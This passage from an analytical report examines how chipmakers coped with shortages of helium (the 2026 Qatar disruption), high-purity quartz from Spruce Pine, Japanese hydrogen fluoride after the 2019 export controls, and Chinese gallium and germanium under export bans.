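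The company said the damage from further strikes on March 18 and 19 would take years to repair, and it expected to lose 14 percent of its annual helium exports as a result. Since Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium, that is less than 5 percent of world supply. The rest of the lost supply was due to the shutdown and the closed strait, and could return much sooner. In June, a source quoted in Reuters' *QatarEnergy Ready to Restart LNG Output, Reach Current Capacity in One Month* (2026) said the undamaged gas facilities could be back at full output within a month.

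The countries that make most AI chips depended heavily on Qatar for helium. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Taiwan got nearly 88 percent of its rare gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier. Customs statistics count helium together with neon, krypton and xenon, so the share for helium alone may differ a little. South Korea, home to the memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix, imported about 65 percent of its helium from Qatar. China depended less on a single country, but *Medical scans and chips* (Liu) reports that it imported more than 83 percent of its helium. The American companies Intel and Micron bought most of their helium in the United States.

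### Stocks that boil away

Fabs blow helium across the back of a wafer during etching to carry heat away and keep the temperature even. Helium is much harder to store than chemicals that come in drums, because it leaks through tiny gaps and turns liquid only at −269°C. Exporters ship it as a liquid in insulated containers that keep it cold for 35 to 48 days. That is long enough to cross an ocean, but the helium then warms up, turns back into gas and escapes through the pressure valves, so the containers can't serve as a reserve.

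Helium containers were also scarce. About 200 were stuck in the Middle East in March, and few spares existed because each cost around $1 million. Phil Kornbluth, a helium consultant, told Chan that the first months would probably be the worst, because suppliers had to move containers to other producers before they could ship more helium from there. The shortage took a few weeks to reach Asian customers, since the helium that Qatar failed to load in early March would not have arrived until later.

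Salt caverns hold large reserves of helium. Petroni and Orru, in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*, count three big sites, in Texas, Germany and Russia. Linde opened a cavern in Beaumont, Texas, in 2025 with room for more than 3 billion cubic feet, or about 85 million cubic meters. The United States, which supplies 43 percent of the world's helium, produced 81 million cubic meters that year. If full, the Beaumont cavern could cover a 30 percent gap in world supply for about a year and a half.

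Linde has not said how full its cavern was, but an analyst at the credit rating firm Moody's told Petroni and Orru that existing caverns held more helium than the chip industry uses in a year. Air Products, another gas supplier, said its cavern in Beaumont had let it keep serving customers after it lost Qatari helium. The US government could do less than it once could, because it had completed the sale of its national helium reserve in Texas in 2024.

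Fabs also held their own helium. Jong-hwan Lee, a South Korean semiconductor professor, thought in March that Samsung and SK Hynix probably had several months' supply. Recycling makes such a stock last longer. Hutcheson (2026), in *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update*, reports that TSMC recovers 80 to 90 percent of the helium it uses. A fab that recovers 80 percent buys only a fifth of the helium it uses, so its stock lasts five times as long as it would without recycling. Raising recovery to 90 percent halves those purchases. Samsung also has a recycling system and is trying to install it faster. But most of this protection depends on equipment that a fab had before the shortage.

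### Who got the remaining helium

Chipmakers use 10 to 15 percent of the world's helium according to Krugel (2026), in *Helium demand balloons as Mideast supplies deflate*, or about a quarter according to the Moody's analyst. Even at the higher figure, the 70 percent of supply that remained was nearly three times what they needed, which left them far better placed than they were with neon.

Chipmakers could also outbid nearly all other helium users because of their profit margins, according to the Moody's analyst. Oxford Economics' *Chip sector has enough helium, for now* (2026) made the same argument in April. Gas suppliers also ration helium by importance during a shortage, and Kornbluth expected chipmaking and medicine to be supplied first.

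Prices rose much more on the spot market than under contract. Spot prices doubled in the first three weeks and had tripled by October, when helium sold for $600 to $1,200 per thousand cubic feet, according to *美伊冲突以来，氦气价格已翻三倍* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news agency Cailian Press (财联社). That was well below an earlier peak of more than $2,000. The spot market normally handles only about 2 percent of sales. Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, raised its helium prices by an average of just over 30 percent from July, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026). If every contract price had risen by 30 percent while spot prices tripled, the average price of helium would have risen by about a third.

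The US chipmaker GlobalFoundries gave one of the few figures for what this cost a fab. It expected its efforts to secure supplies to cut its profit margin by about half a percentage point in each remaining quarter of 2026.

Priority did not fully protect every chipmaker. Polar Semiconductor, which runs a fab in Minnesota, bought helium from three suppliers, and one of them restricted its deliveries, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). The restriction would have hurt Polar much more if that had been its only supplier.

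### American helium and export bans

By July, Taiwanese, South Korean and Japanese buyers were getting more of their noble gases, including helium, from the United States than from any other country, according to *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026). The Cailian Press report says US helium exports had risen 70 percent since the start of the war. The change was especially quick for Taiwan, which had bought almost all of its supply from Qatar the year before. It also replaced dependence on one country with dependence on another, a danger that Wang (2026) raised at the end of July in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*.

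Other governments made the shortage harder to manage by limiting helium exports. Russia restricted them in April, and Ukrainian attacks on Russian energy sites reduced supply further. On July 10, China temporarily banned helium exports. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears*, took this as a sign that Beijing did not expect the trouble in the Middle East to end soon. China imports most of its helium, so the ban probably had little effect on supply to the rest of the world compared with the loss of Qatar's helium. China's plan to build a reserve could matter more, because buying for a reserve during a shortage adds to demand, as magnet buyers found in 2010.

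New producers could do little in the first year. Canada has about a fifth of the world's helium reserves but only 2 percent of production, Krugel reports. It has no plant that can liquefy helium, so companies truck the gas to the United States for processing. They would need more wells, a liquefaction plant, special containers, and rail and port links to sell it to Asia directly. In October, the US Energy Department added helium to its list of critical materials, which gives producers access to more federal financing, according to *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026). The financing may pay for future plants, but it did not produce any helium for fabs in 2026.

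### Whether any fab cut output

Opinion was divided in March. Kornbluth thought the real shortage was a few weeks away, and Lee warned that disrupting just a handful of materials could destabilize chipmaking as a whole. But the experts who spoke to Chan did not expect a full-blown crisis, and Hutcheson (2026), in *The Iran War's Helium disconnect*, predicted that the effect on chip sales would most likely be "a nothing burger".

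The optimists have been right so far. Ten weeks into the war, Hutcheson found no measurable effect on the industry's sales or production. In June, the European chipmakers Infineon and STMicroelectronics reported no effect on their operations, and TSMC did not expect a significant one. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, was more concerned that month and named helium as an overlooked bottleneck for AI chips (Zafar, 2026, *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Warned Helium Could Choke AI Chips in June*). But in November a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis told Marketplace that she had not heard of any company shutting a plant.

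Much of this evidence comes from chipmakers, who have good reason to reassure their customers. A fab that lost a little yield or ran some tools more slowly would probably not announce it. Such losses might not show up in industry totals either, because demand for AI chips was growing so fast. A large cut in output at TSMC, Samsung or SK Hynix would be much harder to hide, since it would delay orders for companies already waiting for chips. Most likely, the helium shortage raised chipmakers' costs and made extra work for them but reduced output very little.

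### The claim that helium has no substitute

Many accounts of the shortage called helium irreplaceable. In Axios' *Iran war deflates critical helium production supplies* (2026), the materials researcher Gavin Harper said nothing could replace it in high-tech and medical uses and called this a "fundamental physical constraint". Lee said nothing could replace it for cooling wafers in current manufacturing processes. An executive at Polar said that 40 to 50 percent of the machines in a fab use helium and that production would stop without it.

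These statements are largely correct about the gas itself. A physicist told Marketplace that a fab could use neon instead of helium, but that it might cost 10,000 times as much. Trade prices suggest a much smaller difference. Ukraine's rare gas exports were worth $228 per cubic meter in 2021, and helium's spot price in October 2026 works out to $21 to $42, so neon might cost five to ten times as much. The main obstacle is neon's small supply. The world made about 0.36 million cubic meters of purified neon in 2017 and makes roughly 190 million cubic meters of helium a year, so all the neon could replace only about 0.2 percent of the helium. Helium also cannot replace neon in DUV lasers, because the lasers perform much worse with it.

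Fabs needed to replace only Qatar's helium, and they could do that with gas from Texas caverns, American wells and their own recycling systems, or with gas that would otherwise have gone to customers willing to pay less. The elasticity of substitution between helium and other gases may be close to zero inside an etching machine, but it is clearly higher across the whole helium market. Similarly, Germany could manage with less Russian gas than its chemical plant managers thought possible.

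The claim would be useful for predicting chip output only if the world lost at least three quarters of its helium, since chipmakers use at most a quarter and can buy before other users. In practice, the loss they can withstand is smaller because contracts and containers take time to rearrange, and it shrinks as their share of demand grows.

### Air and gas fields

Over several years, neon is easier to replace than helium. Any country with a big enough air separation plant can capture neon, and mainly needs equipment, time and a buyer to do so. Helium comes from underground, from natural gas in Qatar and pockets of nitrogen in western Canada, and a country with neither source can't start producing it. Air contains far too little helium to matter. Crude neon is about half neon, so even if the rest were all helium, the plants that supplied the world's neon in 2017 would have yielded at most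 0.36 million cubic meters of helium.

In the first months, losing helium was safer for a chipmaker than losing neon. Most helium went to other users and suppliers had stocks in huge caverns, neither of which was true of neon. A chip industry that lost most of its neon would quickly need to use less of it and need new plants to produce more, but one that loses a third of its helium can take helium from other users for as long as they use enough of it.

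The industry still depends on that arrangement in December 2026. According to the Cailian Press report, some helium production in Qatar resumed in the second half of the year, and some ships were passing through the Strait of Hormuz, but far fewer than before the war. In late October, St. John described Qatar's helium exports as severely curtailed. On December 5, Qatar's energy minister said the two damaged natural gas units would return between mid and late 2029 (Varghese, 2026, *First North Field East LNG train due in first half of '27*). The 14 percent loss of Qatari helium exports will presumably last about as long. The minister said the other supply suspensions would depend on what happens in the strait.

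## Lower-grade materials and the time needed to approve them: quartz and hydrogen fluoride

Quartz and hydrogen fluoride are harder to swap between suppliers than helium, which works the same in a fab whether it comes from Texas or Qatar. They contain traces of other elements that can ruin chips, and these traces vary from one mine or chemical plant to the next. Before a chipmaker uses a new material or supplier in production, it runs a series of tests known as requalification. A company that has lost its usual supplier may find a new one in days and then spend months testing the new supplier's material.

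### How a chipmaker approves a new material

Samsung's *Quality Handbook* (2020) outlines one large chipmaker's approval procedure. The supplier fills in a checklist about its product and capacity, and Samsung audits its factory. A board of Samsung staff then plans a trial on the production line, with a limited schedule to minimize disruption. Engineers take measurements during wafer processing and later check the yield and reliability of the finished chips. Every member of the board has to agree before the change becomes final. Samsung also notifies customers if the change might affect how a chip performs.

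Suppliers usually start with small samples. Befar, a Chinese chemical company, sent many batches of hydrogen fluoride for testing and then supplied small production batches before winning regular orders from South Korean chipmakers, according to Semiconductor Digest. The head of the market research firm TECHCET said in the same article that a new source needs extensive "split-lot" experiments. A lot is a group of wafers that go through the fab together. Engineers treat some of the wafers with the old acid and the rest with the new one, keep everything else the same, and compare the yields.

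Small differences in yield take many chips to detect. To detect a drop from 80 to 79 percent, engineers need about 13,000 chips in each group, even if defects strike chips purely at random. With that many chips, the gap equals two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. Each group would take 13 wafers if a wafer holds 1,000 small chips, but more than 200 if it holds 60 large AI processors.

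Public figures on approval times are incomplete. SemiMedia's *Samsung & SK Hynix import semiconductor raw materials from China* (2019) reports that in July 2019 Samsung expected to need two to three months to learn whether hydrogen fluoride from outside Japan could produce chips of the same quality, and that verification could take longer. The last stage can be much quicker. TMTPost's *韩国ENF Technology已向SK海力士交付首批半导体级氢氟酸* reports that when the Korean supplier ENF Technology passed SK Hynix's quality tests in June 2026, the plan was to run its acid for one or two weeks before extending it to the main memory lines. For laser gas, the whole process takes 3 to 18 months. Some of that wait is unavoidable because trial wafers must go through all the remaining manufacturing steps before the working chips can be counted.

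Chipmakers have financial reasons for this caution. Suppose a fab spends $10 on hydrogen fluoride for each wafer, sells the finished wafer for $10,000, and finds a supplier that charges 20 percent less. Switching saves $2 a wafer, but if the cheaper acid lowers the yield from 80 to 79 percent, the fab loses $125 a wafer. If one contaminated batch ruins 1,000 wafers, the fab loses $10 million and would have to process five million wafers with the cheaper acid to recover it.

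In a shortage, a fab with no acid loses the full $10,000 a wafer, so it would gain from using lower-grade acid even if that cut its yield by a tenth. It would still need to run some tests, because a bad batch may also contaminate machines and spoil wafers that the acid never touched.

### Why crucibles need such pure quartz

To make a silicon crystal, wafer makers dip a small seed crystal into molten silicon and slowly pull it out, so that the silicon solidifies onto the seed. The quartz crucible holds the melt at more than 1,400°C throughout. The hot silicon gradually dissolves the crucible's inner wall, and impurities in the quartz pass into the melt and then into the crystal. Chips depend on tiny, controlled amounts of other elements in the silicon, so stray metal atoms can disrupt how they conduct electricity.

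Quartz with 10 parts per million of impurities already counts as ultra-high purity. Morales's *Chipmakers aren't worried about U.S. quartz mine closures due to Hurricane Helene* gives the required purity as 99.99999999 percent, which would be 100,000 times purer. That figure probably describes the silicon inside the quartz crucible.

Konvoy's *Semiconductors*, an investor newsletter, says wafer makers replace crucibles every few hundred hours. That is consistent with using each crucible only once, if a single run lasts that long.

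### The closure of Spruce Pine

Ed Conway's book *Material World* quotes an industry expert who said that disabling both mines at Spruce Pine could end the world's production of chips and solar panels within six months. The news outlet Hunterbrook repeated the claim when Hurricane Helene closed the mines on September 26, 2024. More than 24 inches of rain fell on the town, and the flood damaged about 40 miles of railway. Semiconductor Digest warned that the railway might take months to repair.

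The companies involved were much calmer. On October 2, The Quartz Corp said the damage was mostly to secondary parts of its site. Z2Data's *Quartz Mine Disruption in Spruce Pine, NC, Threatens Semiconductor Manufacturing* reports that the company also had raw quartz in Norway, where it purifies the material, and stocks of finished product. TSMC, Infineon, Samsung and SK Hynix said they expected no disruption. Morales reports that most chip companies had stockpiles of wafers and could cope with an interruption of a few weeks to a few months.

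Sibelco, the other producer, restarted a little over ten days after the hurricane. It had suffered only minor damage and was already delivering to customers again, according to Tom's Hardware's *Quartz mine crucial for making chips reopens*. TechInsights' *Chip Wars* called the effect on chip markets "virtually non-existent". The firm's index of chip prices slipped, although fear of a shortage should have raised it.

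These events show that stocks could cover a short closure. They don't test the six-month claim, because ten days was too short for anyone to need a substitute. Jabil, an electronics manufacturer, reported that component suppliers saw other grades of quartz as a possible alternative, but there is no sign that a wafer maker had to use one in production.

### What a long closure would require

The solar industry also buys large amounts of quartz from both producers. A solar analyst told Brumfiel and colleagues that the industry's crystal makers would be in serious trouble if a disruption lasted more than a few weeks. Makers of chip wafers could probably outbid them for the remaining quartz, much as chipmakers outbid other users of helium. But if both mines stayed closed, the two industries would be competing for a shrinking stock.

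Quartz from other countries could replace some of the loss. Morales expected it to cost slightly more, while Semiconductor Digest expected it to cost much more because of the extra purification, and still to be less pure than quartz from Spruce Pine. Semiconductor Digest's view is more convincing for crucibles. Only Sibelco and The Quartz Corp can make the premium grades economically and at scale, according to *How has HPQ demand and supply emerged as a hot topic* by the commodity research firm CRU. China has its own quartz and a strong interest in using it, but its solar manufacturers still relied heavily on Spruce Pine in 2024.

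Manufacturers make synthetic quartz from purified chemicals, so they do not need a pure deposit. In 2024 there was not enough of it to meet world demand. Crucible makers can use less of it by putting it only where the crucible touches the silicon. Momentive Technologies' *Quartz Crucibles* lists products with an inner surface of synthetic silica from its factories in Germany and Japan. The walls of the company's 32-inch crucible are about 14 millimeters thick in places. If the synthetic layer were 2 millimeters thick there, it would make up only a seventh of the wall. The rest could perhaps be a lower grade of natural quartz, but it would have to keep its shape for hundreds of hours at very high temperatures.

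These mixed-layer crucibles look like the quickest way to cope with a long closure, because they are already on sale. Expanding production and getting approval would both take longer. The crucible maker has to test the new quartz, the wafer maker has to test the crucible, and the chipmaker may want to test the wafers. If each company took three months and they tested in sequence, approval would take nine months, while the stocks might last only a few months. The companies could save time by running some tests in parallel.

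Wafer makers test their crystals before they sell wafers, so they would probably catch most of the damage from poorer quartz. Chipmakers would then get fewer wafers and pay more for them, but the quality of their chips would be less likely to suffer.

Sibelco is spending $700 million to expand its capacity, according to emorphy's *Two mines in North Carolina are the world's only producer*. That should help meet growing demand, but any capacity added in Spruce Pine would be exposed to the same floods as the existing mines.

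### Japan's controls on South Korea

South Korea's loss of Japanese hydrogen fluoride in 2019 lasted long enough to test the substitutes. On July 4, Japan began to require a separate license for each contract to export hydrogen fluoride, photoresist or fluorinated polyimide to South Korea, instead of bulk licenses that covered many shipments. Japan cited national security, but many saw the move as retaliation for a South Korean court ruling on forced labor during the Second World War.

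Japan exported 479 tons of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea that July, 83.7 percent less than in June, according to The Japan Times (2019). Korean trade statistics show how long the fall lasted:

| Year | Imports of hydrogen fluoride from Japan | Weight | Japan's share of imports by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $67 million | about 38,000 tons | about 43% |
| 2019 | $36.3 million | 19,835 tons | 32.2% |
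| 2020 | $9.4 million | 4,942 tons | 12.8% |
| 2021 | $12.5 million | – | – |
| 2022 | $8.3 million | 3,451 tons | 7.7% |

The figures for 2019 and 2020 come from the Korean technology newspaper ETNews. Those for 2022 come from Asia Economy's *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate*, and the 2018 totals are calculated from the percentage changes in that article. Park, Jung and Moon give the 2021 figure in *Only Brief Success in Self-Reliance of Materials, Parts, and Equipment*. They took that year's rise as a sign that South Korea was returning to Japanese suppliers, but the fall in 2022 suggests that it was not doing so for hydrogen fluoride.

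Japan's 43 percent share is the average for January 2018 to June 2019 in Kim's *Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions* (2024), which uses Korean customs data. Makioka and Zhang's lower figure of 32 percent comes from an international trade database. To separate the effect of the controls from other changes in trade, they compared Japan's hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea with its exports of the same chemical to other countries and with its exports of similar products. By this measure, the controls cut hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea by 96.8 percent in the third quarter of 2019.

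Kim writes that Japan never enforced a restriction, and attributes the fall to uncertainty and extra paperwork. That seems too generous to Japan in the case of the liquid acid. According to Asia Economy's *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports*, Japan delayed approving exports by asking for documents that it normally required for countries under a UN arms embargo, and did not let the producer Stella Chemifa export the acid to South Korea until November. For a fab that uses acid every day, a four-month delay would be almost as disruptive as a ban.

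### Why imports of photoresist rose

Photoresist imports from Japan, by contrast, rose 92 percent in the month of the announcement, then fell sharply as companies used up what they had bought, and were back to normal after a year.

Kim explains the difference with a model of a company that can either stockpile a Japanese material or buy it elsewhere. The risk of a future ban encourages stockpiling, and extra paperwork encourages switching. The model uses earlier estimates of the elasticity of substitution between countries of origin, which were 5.12 for hydrogen fluoride and 2.16 for photoresist. Its results still fit the data when Kim gave all the materials the same elasticity. Buyers' initial dependence on Japan for each material mattered more. Japan supplied 94 percent of photoresist imports, so buyers had few other suppliers.

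An elasticity of 5.12 is very high compared with the estimates from the 2011 earthquake, but it averages over every grade of hydrogen fluoride in trade. It probably overstates how easily Samsung and SK Hynix could switch, because industrial acid is easy to buy from another country, unlike acid pure enough for advanced chips.

The controls on photoresist were also narrow, covering the type used with EUV machines, which made up less than 1 percent of the customs category by weight. Samsung began buying this type from a Belgian company, and Makioka and Zhang count that as a successful substitution. Kim disagrees, because the company belonged to the Japanese chemical maker JSR and Japan's photoresist exports to Belgium rose at the same time. Samsung kept production going but still depended on a Japanese supplier.

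### How quickly Korean chipmakers switched

Korean chipmakers put the first replacement acid into production within about two to three months. By early September 2019, SK Hynix's plant in Wuxi, China, had switched completely to Chinese hydrogen fluoride, according to SemiMedia's *SK Hynix Wuxi Plant has completely used hydrogen fluoride produced in China* (2019). In October, the company began using acid from a Korean supplier after months of quality testing, but it had not replaced all its Japanese acid, Reuters (2019) reported.

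Samsung's timing is less clear. Semiconductor Digest cites a report that Samsung began replacing Japanese acid in September 2019. Makioka and Zhang say that Samsung announced in September 2020 that it was introducing Korean acid, and that this covered only part of its manufacturing process. A fab has many steps that use hydrogen fluoride, and Samsung may have started with the least sensitive ones.

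Korean suppliers increased production over the same period. Moon reports in *Korea Achieves First Self-Reliance in 'Hydrofluoric Acid'* that by January 2020 Soulbrain could mass-produce liquid acid at a purity of twelve nines, or 99.9999999999 percent. SK Materials began mass-producing the gas in mid-2020.

China's share of South Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports rose to 74.9 percent in 2020, but Chinese acid did not replace Japanese acid. Imports from China fell by about $2.8 million that year, and China's share rose only because total imports fell faster, from $113 million to $73 million. ETNews attributes the fall to Korean production, which import statistics don't include. Imports from Taiwan helped fill the gap in the early months, before Korean plants were ready.

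Korean companies could move this fast because they already knew how to make the acid. Baek, Hayakawa and Park (2026) found in *Firm Responses to Export Controls* that listed Korean companies able to make the controlled materials added production capacity without increasing their research spending, and their sales rose. Makioka and Zhang found that investment by four major Korean producers roughly tripled between 2019 and 2020. A country that had to develop the purification technology first would probably take much longer.

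Some of the new supply still came from Japanese companies. They expanded their factories in South Korea and shipped materials through subsidiaries in China and Taiwan, according to Keio Business School's *Three Core Items under Strengthened Export Controls*. This gave them a way to keep their Korean customers while their government restricted exports from Japan.

### The effect on Samsung and SK Hynix

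The controls did little visible damage to chip output. South Korea exported fewer chips in the last quarter of 2019, but demand for memory was weak that year, and Makioka and Zhang call the evidence linking the drop to the controls inconclusive. Large inventories of memory chips also protected buyers. Memory prices had been falling for several months by the end of September, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory makers brace for hydrogen fluoride pricing shock*. The same controls would be more dangerous in 2026, when memory is scarce.

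Makioka and Zhang estimate that South Korea's imports of chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands fell by 98.6 percent in the third quarter of 2019. They suggest that chipmakers put off buying machines because they lacked the chemicals to run them. The memory slump could also explain much of the drop, and a few postponed deliveries of very expensive machines can swing the figures for a single quarter.

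The extra cost of the materials was small. A Korean trade professor told Asia Economy that importers had paid 110 or 120 won for goods that should have cost 100. South Korea imported about $160 million of hydrogen fluoride in 2018, so even a 20 percent premium on all of it would have cost $32 million a year.

### Dependence after the settlement

Japan agreed to lift the controls in March 2023, and South Korea withdrew its complaint at the World Trade Organization. By then, South Korea had replaced most of its Japanese liquid acid but was still buying the most demanding materials from Japan. Japan's share of South Korea's photoresist imports fell from 77.4 percent in 2022 to 65.4 percent in 2024. Japanese companies still held 97 percent of the market for EUV photoresist in 2025, according to SemiMedia's *South Korea pushes semiconductor material self-sufficiency, but key gaps remain* (2025).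 They also dominated the supply of hydrogen fluoride gas for advanced chips, five years after SK Materials began making it, so Korean substitutes had replaced much less of the gas than of the liquid.

Hydrogen fluoride gas may become easier to replace. Befar began producing it for chipmakers in July 2026 at a claimed purity of 99.9999 percent, according to DIGITIMES's *Befar begins production of 6N hydrogen fluoride gas for chipmaking* (2026). The gas still has to pass each chipmaker's tests, and buying it would make South Korea more dependent on China.

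Soulbrain and its South Korean competitors buy their raw material, anhydrous (water-free) hydrogen fluoride, mostly from Chinese producers, then purify it and mix it with water. In May 2026, they were paying about 40 percent more for it than at the start of the year, according to TrendForce's *Anhydrous Hydrogen Fluoride Supply Tightens, Raising Concerns Across Semiconductor Materials Chain* (2026). The closure of the Strait of Hormuz had cut supplies of sulfur, which producers need to make the sulfuric acid used in making hydrogen fluoride.

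A plant in the Korean city of Ulsan, due to open by the end of 2026, is designed to make 50,000 tons of anhydrous hydrogen fluoride a year, or about half of what the country uses. It will need sulfuric acid and the mineral fluorspar, and China mined about 60 percent of the world's fluorspar in 2019.

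## Other trade routes and by-product supply: gallium and germanium

After 2019, Korean chipmakers got some of their Japanese materials through Belgium, China and Taiwan. Gallium and germanium are even easier to reroute because buyers need so little. US manufacturers reported using 19 metric tons of gallium in 2025, less than one ordinary shipping container can carry. Reported US use of gallium barely changed after China's December 2024 ban on sales to the United States, but by April 2026 the price outside China had risen to more than six times its level before the controls.

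A country that China refuses to supply with gallium or germanium can buy from a third country, as long as the third country can still get the metal. But a higher price alone adds little supply in the first few years, because both metals are by-products and their output depends on how much of something else companies produce. Gallium comes from alumina refineries, and germanium comes largely from zinc smelters and coal ash.

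### From licenses to a ban

China began requiring export licenses for gallium and germanium on August 1, 2023. In *China's mineral export restrictions*, a study for the Swedish Institute of International Affairs, Wachtmeister (2025) uses Chinese customs data to show that recorded exports of both metals to the United States and the Netherlands stopped immediately. The Netherlands had been buying most of China's exports of unwrought (raw) gallium and had just joined the US controls on chipmaking machines.

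The December 2024 notice made the US ban official. The notice also prohibited exports to US military users, according to a translation by CSET (2024), a research center at Georgetown University. Its re-export clause made any person or organization, in any country, legally responsible for passing Chinese gallium or germanium to a US buyer.

China then restricted the technology for extracting gallium. CSIS dates this control to January 2025, but the law firm HSF Kramer describes the January text as a consultation draft, and the final version came in July. The earlier rule covered only an older "dissolution method", according to CSET (2025), while the new one covers extraction with ion exchange and resins.

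In November 2025, after Presidents Trump and Xi met, China suspended its US export ban until November 27, 2026. Three days before that date, it extended the suspension to January 27, 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The licensing rule and the ban on military sales remain in force, according to Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The wider trade truce expires on January 10. In early December 2026, a civilian buyer in the United States can therefore apply for Chinese gallium but may not get it.

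### How trade moves around a ban

Suppose China exports 100 tons of a metal a year, 20 to the United States and 80 to other countries. It then bans US sales but still offers 100 tons to everyone else. German traders can buy the extra 20 tons and resell them to US customers, or a German refiner can sell its own metal to those customers and use Chinese metal at home. The United States still gets 20 tons but pays somewhat more because of the detour. If China also cuts its total exports to 60 tons, rerouting cannot replace the lost 40, and all buyers outside China compete for the remaining 60.

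The gallium controls began close to the first case and moved toward the second. Hart and Funaiole report in *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* that US customs recorded raw gallium from China until March 2025, about 19 months after it had disappeared from China's own records of exports to the United States. US import statistics list goods by country of origin, so Chinese gallium resold from another country would still count as Chinese. A US company reported in July 2025 that Chinese suppliers were mislabeling gallium and sending it through third countries, much as smugglers had done with rare earths around 2010.

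Germanium seems to have taken a similar route through Belgium, home of the refiner Umicore. Wachtmeister found that Belgium bought much more Chinese germanium after licensing began, while it was also a major supplier to the United States. Those purchases stopped in May 2025, the month China launched a campaign against smuggling and resale. The timing suggests diversion but doesn't prove it, because some of that germanium may have stayed in Belgium.

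By then, China was supplying much less to everyone, and almost every country outside China faced a shortage, even though the ban named only the United States. Tolcin reports that China's exports of germanium metal fell from 36.7 tons in the first nine months of 2023 to 7.5 tons in the same months of 2025. Hart and Funaiole report that exports of unwrought gallium fell 94 percent in 2025, and Wachtmeister found that they were near zero throughout the year.

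### The case that the controls failed

In *Sand Slipping Through Fingers*, a study for the Takshashila Institution in India, Kumar and Kotasthane (2026) conclude that China's controls did not curb US use of gallium or germanium. They would have considered the controls successful if US consumption had dropped and American companies had found no other source or material. They would also count a price rise as a success, unless it brought new producers into the market.

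The study relies mainly on annual figures from the US Geological Survey. The latest ones, from Schnebele and Tolcin, are:

| Metric tons | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US imports of gallium metal | 8.9 | 11.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 | 25.0 |
| US imports of gallium arsenide wafers (gross weight) | 306 | 424 | 163 | 152 | 110 |
| Reported US gallium consumption | 17.1 | 19.7 | 17.8 | 18.7 | 19.0 |
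| US imports of germanium, as metal and dioxide | 30 | 29 | 36 | 32 | 24 |
| US exports of germanium, as metal and dioxide | 5.9 | 6.7 | 6.1 | 9.1 | 7.0 |

Gallium consumption dipped in 2023 and then recovered, even during the year of the formal ban. Kumar and Kotasthane found that American buyers had turned to Canada, Japan and Germany for gallium metal. China had supplied only 4.8 percent of US imports of gallium arsenide wafers before the controls, and its share then fell below 1 percent. It jumped to 79 percent in November 2024, just before the ban, and imports from China ended in April 2025. Kumar and Kotasthane also attribute the replacement of some of the lost imports to US wafer production.

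The third measure favored China, as international retail prices for the high-purity metals rose by more than 200 percent. Kumar and Kotasthane give this less weight because consumption held up. They argue that China leads in these metals because it sells them cheaply, and that other countries can learn to make them if prices stay high. They say an export control should work better on something that few others know how to make, such as an advanced lithography machine.

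Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They describe a rise of almost 400 percent in gallium metal imports in 2025, but that is the rise in value, and imports rose 127 percent by weight. They also compare four-year averages to infer that China's share of these imports dropped sharply in 2022. The average could also have fallen because an unusual year dropped out of it, and Hart and Funaiole put China's share in 2022 alone at about 38 percent.

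Stock levels are better evidence that gallium kept reaching US users. These users held 3.4 tons at the end of 2024, about nine weeks' supply, and would have run out by March 2025 if deliveries had stopped. At the end of 2025 they still held 3.4 tons.

The germanium case depends on guesswork, as Kumar and Kotasthane partly admit, because the Geological Survey has published no US consumption estimate since 2021. They think companies stocked up in 2023 and 2024 and used those stocks in 2025. The trade figures fit this idea well. Net imports averaged about 23 tons a year in 2021 and 2022, rose to 30 tons in 2023 and fell to 17 tons in 2025, and the average for 2023 to 2025 was again about 23 tons. American users could therefore have kept their supply steady if someone stored the extra germanium from 2023, but those stocks would have been gone by the end of 2025.

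### Record prices and steady use

The price of gallium outside China reached a record $1,850 per kilogram in April 2026, more than three times its level at the start of 2025. Hart and Funaiole take this as evidence of a severe shortage. Such a shortage can coexist with steady US use, partly because gallium is such a small expense. Buying 19 tons at the record price would cost $35 million, which is $27 million more than at the average US import price in 2024. In 2025 the United States spent $120 million on gallium arsenide wafers alone, and the devices made from them are worth far more.

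Few buyers paid the spot price in 2025. Schnebele estimates that US importers paid an average of $580 per kilogram that year. CSIS puts the Rotterdam price at $687 in May, and prices kept rising after that. As with neon and helium, most buyers probably had contracts that delayed the increase.

The dates also differ, since Kumar and Kotasthane had consumption data only to the end of 2025, four months before the record. By late May 2026, high-purity gallium in Europe cost about $2,350 per kilogram, according to SMM's *High-Purity Gallium Prices Surge in Europe, Spot Trading Reaches $2,350/kg* (2026). Consumption figures for 2026 could be worse.

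China also kept exporting wrought gallium, which is further processed than raw metal. Wachtmeister found that these exports averaged only 4 percent less after the controls than before. Most had gone to Japan and Germany. Trade agencies record gallium in different ways, so this figure may be unreliable. If it is roughly right, foreign manufacturers were getting far more Chinese gallium than the near-zero exports of raw metal suggest.

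Recycling supplied some of the rest. Germany, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Slovakia were the main sources of US gallium metal in 2025, and none of them produces significant amounts from ore. They recover it from semiconductor manufacturing waste, much of which began as Chinese metal. If half the gallium entering a factory returns as scrap, each new ton supports two tons of use in total. But recyclers can't sustain this supply without new metal. Neo Performance Materials, the main North American supplier, said in early 2026 that a lack of scrap was holding back its business.

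### What US consumption data miss

The reported 19 tons leave out most of the gallium that Americans use. CSIS estimates that US consumption could be as high as 200 tons a year, counting the gallium in imported wafers, magnets and LEDs. The 110 tons of gallium arsenide wafers imported in 2025 would alone have contained about 53 tons of gallium, since gallium makes up about 48 percent of the compound by weight.

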